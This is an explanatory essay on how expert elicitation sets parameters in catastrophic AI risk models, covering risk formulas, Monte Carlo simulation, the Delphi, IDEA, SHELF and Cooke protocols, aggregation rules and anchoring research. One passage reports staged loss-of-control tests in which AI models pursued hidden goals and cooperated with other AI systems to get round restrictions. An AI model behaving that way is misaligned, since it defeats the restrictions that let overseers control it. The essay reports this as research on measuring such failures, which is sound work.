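# Using expert judgement to set the numbers in catastrophic AI risk models

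## Why models of unprecedented catastrophes depend on expert judgement

A risk model is a formal account of how a harm could happen. The modeller writes down a sequence of events that ends in the harm, assigns a number to each factor in the sequence, and uses those numbers to calculate an overall probability or an expected loss. Nuclear engineers have built such models since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and insurers use similar ones for floods. Researchers have recently begun to build risk models for artificial intelligence (AI), partly because regulators have started to ask for them. These models cover cyberattacks and biological attacks that AI systems could make easier, and catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system.

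Because no AI catastrophe has happened, modellers cannot take their numbers from past cases, as an actuary who models floods can. They instead ask people who know the field to supply the numbers, a practice known as expert elicitation.

### The factors and their product

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often something sets the sequence of events off, how probable it is that the sequence then runs to its end, and how much harm results. For deliberate misuse they split the first term in two, because AI could act on each half separately. Easier tools may draw in more attackers, and faster tools may let each attacker try more often. The model then has four factors:

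expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

A model's parameters are the numbers that modellers have to fill in. They usually break success down into several steps and give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

In an invented example, forty criminal groups each attack five companies a year, which makes 200 attempts. The attackers get into the company's network in 30% of attempts. Once in, they escape detection long enough to do damage half the time, and in 40% of those cases they extort money. The probability of success is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, so about 12 of the 200 attempts succeed. At $2 million per successful attack, the expected annual loss is $24 million.

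Now suppose that AI tools let each group make eight attempts a year instead of five, and raise the chance of getting in from 30% to 45%. There are now 320 attempts, 9% of them succeed, and the expected loss is $57.6 million. The extra $33.6 million is the uplift, the part of the damage that is due to AI. These two fairly modest changes multiply the loss by 2.4, and errors in the estimates multiply in the same way. A modeller who set all six numbers in the first version 50% too high would overstate the loss more than elevenfold, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

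Real scenarios also contain alternative routes. If an attacker has two independent ways in, with 30% and 20% chances of success, the modeller multiplies the chances of failure (0.7 × 0.8) and subtracts the result from one, which gives a 44% chance that at least one works.

Modellers must use judgement to decide how finely to divide a scenario into steps. Murray and colleagues argue that small steps are easier to estimate and easier to match with tests of what an AI system can do. But small steps also commit the modeller to particular routes, and an attacker may take one that nobody wrote down. An expert who is asked a broader question, such as whether a group will get in at all, can allow for such routes without naming them. Experts may also picture different mechanisms behind the same small step, in which case their combined estimate describes no attack that any of them had in mind.

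### What fills the gaps in the record

How much judgement a model needs depends on what has already happened. A base rate is how often an event has occurred among a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Choosing that class takes judgement even when data are plentiful. For example, the yearly chance that a company suffers an attack depends on whether one counts all companies, only large ones, or only hospitals in one country.

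Ordinary ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, are common enough to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the four-factor form to cyberattacks, takes its starting values from threat-intelligence data and historical case studies, and has an expert review them. These values assume little or no use of AI, whose contribution is harder to find in the data. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report from a workshop of 22 experts that damage figures differ widely between sources, and that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role even where other sources confirm it. They also expect the baseline to become harder to establish, because attacks carried out without AI will become hard to identify. Experts are therefore needed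 even for ransomware, mainly to estimate the uplift from AI.

Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, so they provide only a partial record for estimating the risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models an attack that has never occurred, in which an individual or a group of at most five people causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti sets the model's six parameters using case studies of past bioterrorism, reference classes in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. Assuming no further advance in AI, he estimates the probability of such an attack at 0.15% a year, and gives a 90% probability that the true value lies between 0.02% and 1.4% (a 90% credible interval).

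The absence of such an attack is also evidence, but it only sets an upper limit on the probability, as Murray and colleagues point out for biological weapons. That limit is loose. Suppose an event has not happened in fifty years and its probability was the same each year. If that probability were 6%, the chance of fifty years without the event would be only about one in twenty, so 6% looks too high. At 0.15% the chance is 93%, and at 0.01% it is 99.5%. Nobody could choose between those last two values from the record, so the choice rests on judgement, even though the higher value implies fifteen times as many expected deaths.

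There is no record of loss of control over an AI system. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call such scenarios "by definition unprecedented". Modellers usually estimate the risk without AI first and then add the uplift from AI, but they cannot do that here because the risk does not exist without AI.

Researchers can stage failures instead. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes contained tests of 13 AI models in four kinds of failure, with five scenarios for each. These include pursuing hidden goals and cooperating with other AI systems to get round restrictions. A score designed to predict failures correlated strongly with each model's average failure rate (r = 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The tests provide good evidence about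 staged failures, but they do not measure a separate parameter, which is how often a system that fails in a contained test would cause a catastrophe outside it.

Capability tests have the same limit in the cyber domain. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, measures what a system can do, but a risk model needs an estimate of what attackers would achieve with it. To produce that estimate, Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts a series of hacking puzzles. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would complete one step of an attack if that puzzle were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Professional forecasters supplied the baseline probability of 25% for the same step without AI. Both probabilities came from judgement, but the test results gave the experts something definite to reason from. Jackson and colleagues warn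 in their workshop paper that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to calibrate on.

All this assumes that the modeller has thought of the right scenario. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They suspect that much of the danger from advanced AI lies in the last group. Their model for imagining such events is an exercise in the US federal terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed fictional attack, in one case a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. The exercise shows that professionals can estimate the harm from an event that has never happened, but a risk model also needs the event's probability, which the insurers did not estimate.

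### Chance, ignorance and degrees of belief

Next year's loss in the invented ransomware case is uncertain for two reasons. Even if the 6% success rate were exactly right, the number of successful attacks would vary around 12, with perhaps 8 in one year and 16 in another. Statisticians call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and more research on the success rate would not reduce it. The success rate may also be wrong. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, which evidence can reduce.

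A published range can reflect uncertainty about a model's parameters or the spread of individual outcomes. In the simulations of Murray and colleagues, the ranges reflect only the experts' uncertainty about average parameter values and leave out the spread of individual outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this omission probably understates the total risk where a few extreme events cause much of the harm.

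For ransomware, a probability can be a frequency, such as 6 successes in 100 attempts. This decade happens only once, so "a 2% probability that people lose control of an AI system this decade" is instead a subjective probability, a statement of how strongly someone believes that the event will occur. In betting terms, it means that the person regards $2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The person's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. They must give 98% to the event not happening, and must not rate a narrow scenario as more probable than a broad one that includes it.

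No single outcome proves a 2% forecast wrong, but researchers can check a forecaster's calibration across many forecasts, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About a fifth of the events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should occur. Nobody can run this check on forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes, so researchers have to judge forecasters by their performance on other questions.

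Some writers doubt that these numbers mean much. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people can sometimes list the possible events without being able to assign probabilities to them, and Carpenter and colleagues think AI is a worse case because even the list is incomplete. A defender of subjective probability can answer that whoever decides to release an AI system, or to hold it back, is already acting on some view of the odds and might as well state it. That seems right, but a number that an expert gives only because one is required may reflect very little knowledge, and it looks the same on the page as a number based on decades of data.

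### Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks

Since experts are unsure of their numbers, modellers usually ask them for ranges. They can then use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the ranges through to the result. A computer picks a random value for each parameter from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution that shows, for example, the probability that the expected annual loss exceeds $50 million.

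Suppose that each of the six numbers in the ransomware case has a 90% range from two-thirds of its stated value to one and a half times that value. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the loss runs from about $9 million to $65 million. If the errors are fully correlated, because an expert who overrates attackers at one step overrates them at every step, it runs from about $2 million to $270 million. The simulation shows what the stated ranges imply under a given assumption about how the errors are correlated, but it adds no knowledge about the parameters. That assumption can affect the result more than the range for any one parameter.

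Modellers can write the assumption down as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. For instance, arrows can run from an attacker's skill to several steps of an attack, so that a skilled group does better at all of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for AI risk partly because modellers can combine different kinds of evidence in them and update the result as new evidence arrives.

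A network with two variables shows how updating works. Suppose experts think there is a 10% probability that a new AI system has a particular dangerous capability. A test flags 80% of systems that have the capability and 20% of those that do not. If the test flags the new system, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

The number of probabilities a network needs grows quickly as causes are added. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities unless the modeller simplifies, and an expert has to judge each one for which data are lacking. Modellers therefore leave out some links. Murray and colleagues do not connect the number of attackers with the probability of success, although they expect that a higher probability would attract more attackers.

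### Numbers or words

If the same experts gave their judgement in words instead of numbers, they might say that AI "significantly" increases the danger. Murray and colleagues object that such a claim is very hard to falsify. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly losses do not change, the modellers know that they have something to correct. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that numbers make it easier to compare dangers and to find the steps at which AI helps an attacker most. They also warn of quantitative bias, the habit of giving a figure more weight than its accuracy deserves. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly worried that very detailed models may look accurate while resting on poorly grounded assumptions.

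The argument from falsifiability is strongest for ransomware, which causes losses every year that can be compared with a model's estimates. It is much weaker for loss of control, because testing the model would require the outcome everyone is trying to prevent.

Some uses of a model depend less on accurate inputs than others. In the invented case, a defence that halves the attackers' chance of getting in also halves the expected loss, whatever the other five numbers are. But whether the loss exceeds a limit of $50 million depends on all six. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two models may disagree widely about annual damage and still rank the same defences in the same order.

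Murray and colleagues estimate that one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. Those people could write a plain verbal assessment in an afternoon. Expert-judged inputs make a model more useful than that assessment only if the experts' numbers contain information that their words would lose, and if the decision depends on differences large enough to show up in those numbers.

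## How structured elicitation turns opinions into model inputs

Structured elicitation means asking experts for numbers under a written protocol. The protocol specifies in advance who answers, what the question means, when the experts may talk to each other and how the organisers combine the answers, so that others can repeat or criticise the exercise. The best-known protocols are the Delphi method, IDEA, the Sheffield framework (SHELF) and Roger Cooke's classical model. They begin with similar preparation and differ mainly in what happens after the experts write down their first numbers.

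### Choosing experts and wording the question

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that age, experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. The best guide is a person's record on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have one. They therefore advise recruiting 10 to 20 people who can understand the questions and whose backgrounds and specialisms vary as much as possible. Beyond about 6 to 12, extra members improve the group's answers only slightly.

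Panels on AI risk often fall short of this, because few people know both AI and the field in which an attacker would use it. Murray and colleagues invited twenty people to their pilot, which used hacking puzzles. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but two of those seven had misread what was asked, which left five.

A question is precise enough if people who later learned all the facts would have to agree on the answer. It must therefore specify a place, a time period, a unit and a way of measuring. Hemming and colleagues also recommend asking for frequencies where possible (for example, "In how many of 100 attempts?") and having at least two specialists from outside the panel check the draft questions.

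The loose wording of the pilot left several details open. During the session, the experts asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminal group had to create its malware, how good the group was at using AI, and whether the AI system could solve the puzzle once or every time. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were answering on slightly different assumptions, so part of the spread in the estimates came from those assumptions rather than from disagreement about AI. Their later methodology fixed one of these gaps by specifying that the system solves the puzzle more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at harder ones.

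Narrowing a question makes its answer clearer but leaves out more of the danger. A question about groups of ten people who attack hospitals for up to ninety days covers only a small part of it, so the modeller must estimate the rest separately or leave it out.

### Training and the first estimates

Many specialists have never had to state what they know as a probability, so organisers train them first. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions whose answers will soon be known, on topics such as the weather, traffic incidents or share prices. Murray and colleagues added simple calibration exercises. They also brought in superforecasters, who are generalists with a documented record of accurate forecasts, to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

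Hemming and colleagues withhold background information until the experts have made their first estimates, because people anchor on any figure they have just seen. Murray and colleagues instead provide base rates, incident reports and similar past cases at the start. Withholding this material keeps the first estimates independent, but an expert who does not know the base rate may start from a worse number of their own.

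In IDEA, each expert then answers four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the extremes first so that they consider how the value could turn out very low or very high before settling on a best guess. Asking for "plausible" extremes discourages useless limits such as 0% and 100%. Experts choose their own confidence level because, according to research that Hemming and colleagues cite, people are less overconfident when they do so than when the organisers ask for a range at a fixed confidence level.

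Since one expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 90% sure, the analyst rescales all the ranges to a common level. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, then

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert estimates that 30% of attempts succeed, gives a range of 20% to 50%, and is 80% sure the true value lies within it. Adjusting the range to a common confidence level of 90% widens it to 18.75% to 52.5%. This adjustment is a rule of thumb for comparing experts' answers on a graph, and experts who dislike the result can change it in the next round.

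IDEA drops the fourth question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, such as losing control of an AI system this decade, because they would have to give a probability about a probability. The question causes less trouble when the probability is a share of many attempts, which someone could in principle count.

Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. But a risk model with 20 parameters, each at five levels of AI capability, requires 100 four-part answers from every expert in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues therefore let their experts work separately over a longer period and skipped parameters that AI could hardly change, including steps that already had a baseline probability above 85%.

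### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends each expert a questionnaire, collects the answers, and returns an anonymous summary of the group's numbers and reasons. The experts, who never meet, then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the numbers settle or a set limit is reached. Anonymity prevents the most senior or most talkative person from deciding the result and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But the experts can't ask each other what they meant, so a misreading may survive every round. The answers may also converge simply because people drift towards the middle value they have seen, which makes the panel look more certain although nobody has learned anything.

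IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates and adds a discussion. The experts first make their estimates alone, and the facilitator then shows everyone's answers under codenames. In the discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the value so high or so low. The experts do not have to agree. They each make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single discussion to a Delphi process makes the estimates more accurate.

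In one example, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a coral reef. All but one gave a figure of 0.5 or less, and the exception pulled the mean up to 10.16. After a discussion, three experts revised their figures and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Discussion worked less well in the hacking pilot, where Murray and colleagues had split the panel into two groups. For the fourth of five puzzles, the three remaining members of one group began at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two remaining members of the other began at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. The first group came to see puzzle-solving as a sign of real skill, while the second thought real attacks were too messy for isolated puzzles to reveal much. Members of each group moved closer together, but the groups ended about 25 percentage points apart. If the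 organisers had run only one group, they would have seen near-agreement and could not have known how much the estimates depended on which arguments came up.

The Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, asks a group of experts for a single shared answer. The experts read a summary of the evidence and meet in a workshop. Each expert privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers and displays the curves together. After the experts explain their differences, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer who had heard the discussion would now believe. The group agrees on a curve for this observer, and the facilitator reads back what it implies ("one chance in ten that the value exceeds 40%") until the experts accept it.

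SHELF is meant to avoid mechanically averaging numbers that rest on different evidence. But it brings back the group pressure that Delphi was designed to remove, and the result depends heavily on the facilitator. Readers also can't see who disagreed, or by how much, unless the organisers publish the individual curves alongside the agreed one.

### Cooke's classical model

In Cooke's classical model (1991), the organisers test the experts and give more weight to those who do well, so the experts do not need to agree. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers test questions (also called seed or calibration questions) whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For every question, the expert usually gives three values, which the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and if the expert is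 well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the respective bins.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With N test questions, let s be the share of true answers that fell in a bin and p the share that should have fallen there. The organisers add up over the four bins:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

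The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It comes from a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

On a test of ten questions, an expert scores 0.68 for calibration if one true answer falls above their 95% value for that question and the other nine split five and four around their medians. The score is 0.10 if two true answers fall below their 5% values, two fall above their 95% values, and the other six split evenly around the medians. If three fall below and three above, with the other four split evenly, the score is 0.002.

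An expert could avoid such misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If a bin has probability p and takes up a share r of this interval, the information score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 spreads the probability evenly and scores zero, while one who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16.

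An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers use these weights to combine the experts' distributions. They then score the combined distribution as if it were another expert's, and choose the cut-off that gives it the highest product of the two scores. In practice, calibration almost entirely determines the weights, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ by much less. In the example above, the expert with six misses would get less than a hundredth of the weight of the expert with one miss, even with an information score twice as high.

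### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Poor calibration, which the weights are meant to correct, is common. When Calleo recomputed the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, 75.1% had a calibration score below 0.05. Experts could rate themselves instead of being tested, but *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) warns that this would give overconfident people more influence, and cites a finding that women rated their own expertise lower than men did. If nobody knows how well the experts perform, the principle of indifference, which *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) lists in its review of methods, leads to equal weights.

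Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies and reported that performance weights did better. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens judged the weights using the model's own scoring formula and the same test questions that had set the weights. This objection is serious because almost any method looks good on the data used to tune it.

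Later researchers tested performance weighting with cross-validation, setting the experts' weights on some of the test questions and scoring the combined judgement on the others. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reported the results for 33 studies. In 26 of them, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative, but the equally weighted ones were better calibrated. The choice between them therefore depends on how much calibration one will give up for a narrower range. Someone modelling a catastrophe should probably give up very little, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the outcomes that matter.

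Calleo instead tested computer-generated experts, who answered 20 test questions and then 40 new ones. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, which gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, performance weights ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights. The simulated panels always contained some well-informed, well-calibrated members, and their skill always carried over to the new questions, neither of which is guaranteed in a real panel.

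Critics also point out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts may not get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's concern that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid. The studies that Calleo examined used a median of ten test questions, and with so few, one more miss can change a score a lot. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every test question had calibration scores below 0.001. The optimised model still gave one of them 98.2% of the weight, though a reader who saw only the result would take it for the view of a panel.

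### Test questions for an AI catastrophe

Performance weighting therefore needs test questions that call on the same knowledge as the real ones. Researchers on political violence could ask how many terrorist attacks had happened in each world region in a given year. AI risk researchers have no comparable record of past catastrophes to draw test questions from.

Some parameters earlier in a risk model have usable test questions. For the uplift from AI, the organisers could ask what percentage of participants completed a task with AI help in a finished but unpublished trial. For the number of attempts, they could ask how many ransomware incidents a given agency will record next quarter. Questions about future events suit a field in which experts read new results as soon as they appear, because the experts can't have already seen the answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using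 the IDEA protocol* describes such a test, in which 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef and the researchers waited for the outcomes. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions about cyber uplift trials before the results come in.

As a cruder check, they also sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three falsified estimates. This is good evidence that one reviewer read carefully, in a field where he had facts to compare the numbers with.

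The answers to a set of AI questions would also tend to share a cause. If AI progress suddenly speeds up, most of the true answers will be higher than expected, and a well-calibrated expert will miss many at once. Calleo shows that this distorts the scores. In the study of political violence, the 21 test questions carried only as much information as about 11 independent ones (8 to 15, depending on the assumptions). In his model, if the answers to every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

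Small probabilities are even harder to test. If an expert says 0.1% for events whose true probability is 1%, the organisers would need about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such event. Test questions can show who understands AI's effect on particular steps of an attack, but giving those people more weight on the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe assumes that they are also good at estimating that probability.

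### From a range to a distribution

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a full distribution for each parameter, but an IDEA answer supplies only three values and a confidence level, so the modeller has to choose a curve that fits them. Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution for probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1, so the simulation can never draw an impossible value, and its two shape parameters allow it to skew in either direction.

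The expert in the earlier example gave a lowest value of 20%, a highest of 50% and a best guess of 30%, with 80% confidence in the range. A beta distribution with parameters 5 and 10 approximates this judgement. It peaks at 31% and puts 78% of its probability between 20% and 50%. Its mean is 33%, higher than the best guess because the range extends further above that guess than below it.

Quantities such as the damage per attack have no natural upper limit at 1. For these Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If m is its peak, or mode, its mean is

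(a + 4m + b)/6

Suppose the same expert puts the damage from a successful attack at $2 million to $10.5 million, with a best guess of $4.5 million and again 80% confidence. The expert sees a 20% chance that the true value lies outside that range, so the curve's minimum a and maximum b have to lie further out than the expert's limits. Murray and colleagues use a computer to adjust a and b until the curve matches the stated confidence. Here a minimum of about zero and a maximum of $18 million put 80% of the weight between $2 million and $10.5 million. The mean is then $6 million, compared with about $5.1 million if the expert's limits were used as a and b.

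Multiplying the expert's two best guesses gives an expected loss of $1.35 million per attempt (0.30 × $4.5 million). Multiplying the means of the fitted curves gives $2 million, almost 50% more, from the same answers. The larger figure is right if the expert's best guess was the most likely value, which is how Murray and colleagues read it. But the basic IDEA protocol does not define "best guess", and Hemming and colleagues note that it could be a mean, a median or a mode. If this expert meant the mean, the fitted curves overstate the expected loss. Organisers can prevent this by explaining in advance how they will use the best guess, and by showing experts the fitted curve afterwards.

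The choice of curve also determines how bad the worst case can be. No draw from this PERT distribution can exceed $18 million. A hard maximum may be acceptable for ordinary ransomware, but a few extreme epidemics could account for most epidemic deaths, so capping those losses could leave much of the risk out of the model.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.3% and 10%. Their mean is 3.4%, their median is 0.3%, and their geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 0.31%. The choice of rule thus changes the result elevenfold before anyone has touched the rest of the model. The rules also respond differently when the panel changes:

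| Rule | Original panel | Lowest expert says 0.0001% | Highest expert says 30% | Two more experts say 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4% | 3.4% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Geometric mean | 0.31% | 0.07% | 0.45% | 0.08% |

The mean is defensible when any of the experts may be right and the decision depends on expected loss. If each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the overall probability is 3.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the expert who said 10%. This result is reasonable if that expert thought of a danger the others missed, but very misleading if that expert misread the question.

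The median of the experts' answers protects against a misreading or a typing error, because one extreme answer hardly changes it. For the same reason, it discards a correct warning from a minority. It suits a large panel in which the organisers cannot question every outlier, but with three experts it is just the middle expert's answer.

The geometric mean treats 0.01% and 1% as equally far from 0.1%. It makes sense when the experts have seen much the same evidence and their errors are multiplicative, as they would be if each expert had multiplied several uncertain estimates together. It is a poor choice if some experts give tiny numbers carelessly. An expert might use either 0.01% or 0.0001% to mean "almost impossible", but on a panel of three, choosing the lower number cuts the result by more than three-quarters. A single answer of zero makes the whole estimate zero.

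A modeller can also keep all three opinions by using a mixture of distributions. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws the value from that expert's distribution. The results cluster around 0.01%, 0.3% and 10%. Their mean is still about 3.4% if each expert's distribution is centred on their estimate, but the clusters show that no expert believes the risk is 3.4%, and that there is roughly a one in three chance that it is above 1%.

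Most applications of IDEA instead average the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. Suppose each of the three experts gives a range from a third of their estimate to three times it. The averaged range runs from 1.1% to 10.3%, which excludes everything that two of them consider plausible. Hemming and colleagues recommend this method because it is quick and easy to understand, but they acknowledge that it performed poorly compared with combining fitted distributions in large cross-validation studies that drew on a database of 73 elicitations.

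A mixture can also keep each expert's views together across the steps of a model. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance of success and another gives each 90%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 1% and 81% for the whole attack, with a mean of 41%. A modeller who averages each step first gets 50% × 50% = 25%, which relies on a 50% estimate that neither expert gave. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking every parameter in each run from the same expert.

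Even a mixture depends on who is on the panel, because it weights each view by the share of experts who hold it. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise organisers to publish every expert's second-round estimate alongside the combined one. In the three-expert example, a reader could then see that the panel's 3.4% comes almost entirely from one person and ask what that person knows.

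## Experiments on anchoring, question wording and overconfidence

Every elicitation protocol requires people to turn what they know into a number. Psychologists have studied this step in controlled experiments since the 1970s and found that irrelevant details can change people's answers substantially.

### The wheel experiment and tests on professionals

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known experiment on anchoring. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of students, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among students who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

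Researchers measure the effect of an anchor by dividing the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors. A score of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. In the wheel experiment, the score was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students a series of factual questions in 1995 and found an average score of about 0.5. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four of those questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a larger effect than the original on all four.

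Anchoring is much less certain when people merely see a number nearby. An early study reported that diners would spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but in 2020 David Shanks and colleagues found little sign of such effects. The strong results come from experiments that ask people to compare a quantity with the anchor before estimating it. Experts do roughly the same when asked how far AI would raise a stated baseline.

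Anchoring affects professionals too. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents in Arizona inspected a real house and received information packs that differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference between these valuations was 41% of the difference between the listing prices, compared with 48% for business students. Few of the agents named the listing price among their main considerations.

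A listing price carries some information about a house, so the estate agents were not simply making a mistake when they were influenced by it. In 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested the effect of a number that carried no information about the case. They had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months after a 3 and about eight months after a 9. Specialists on an AI risk panel usually have less evidence than an agent who has just walked through the house, so there is little reason to expect them to resist anchoring better, though none of these experiments tested them.

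### Why anchors work and what reduces their effect

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. They gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written in ascending order. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there.

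If this explanation is right, making people try harder should help. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that payments and warnings helped when people had produced the anchor themselves, for example by starting from 1776 to work out when George Washington became president, but did little when the experimenter had supplied it. Joseph Simmons and colleagues later found that payment could help even with a supplied anchor if people knew whether to adjust up or down, which experts on an unprecedented event often do not know.

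Strack and Mussweiler instead explained anchoring by selective recall. In their account, asking people whether a car is worth more than 5,000 marks makes them think of facts that would justify that price, and those facts then dominate their estimate. Thinking harder in the same way would only bring up more one-sided facts, so the remedy is to have people look for reasons against the anchor.

In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked 60 German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. The two groups' valuations differed by roughly 1,000 marks. When the experimenter also asked for arguments against the price they had heard, the gap fell to roughly 350. This is some of the best evidence for any countermeasure to anchoring because the subjects were professionals working in their own field. It also supports the IDEA protocol's practice of having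 the facilitator ask what could make a value much higher or lower. But the mechanics could look for counterarguments in the car in front of them, and an expert on AI-assisted epidemics may have little to recall on either side.

### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The anchoring experiments mostly concern quantities of ordinary size. For very small probabilities, the way of asking can matter far more.

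In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for superforecasters and subject specialists. For comparison, it also surveyed 912 college graduates online. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked the same group to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The institute's research director described these results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

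For AI, the two answers differ by a factor of 600,000. In a model that multiplies the probability by a world population of 8 billion, expected deaths fall from 160 million to about 270.

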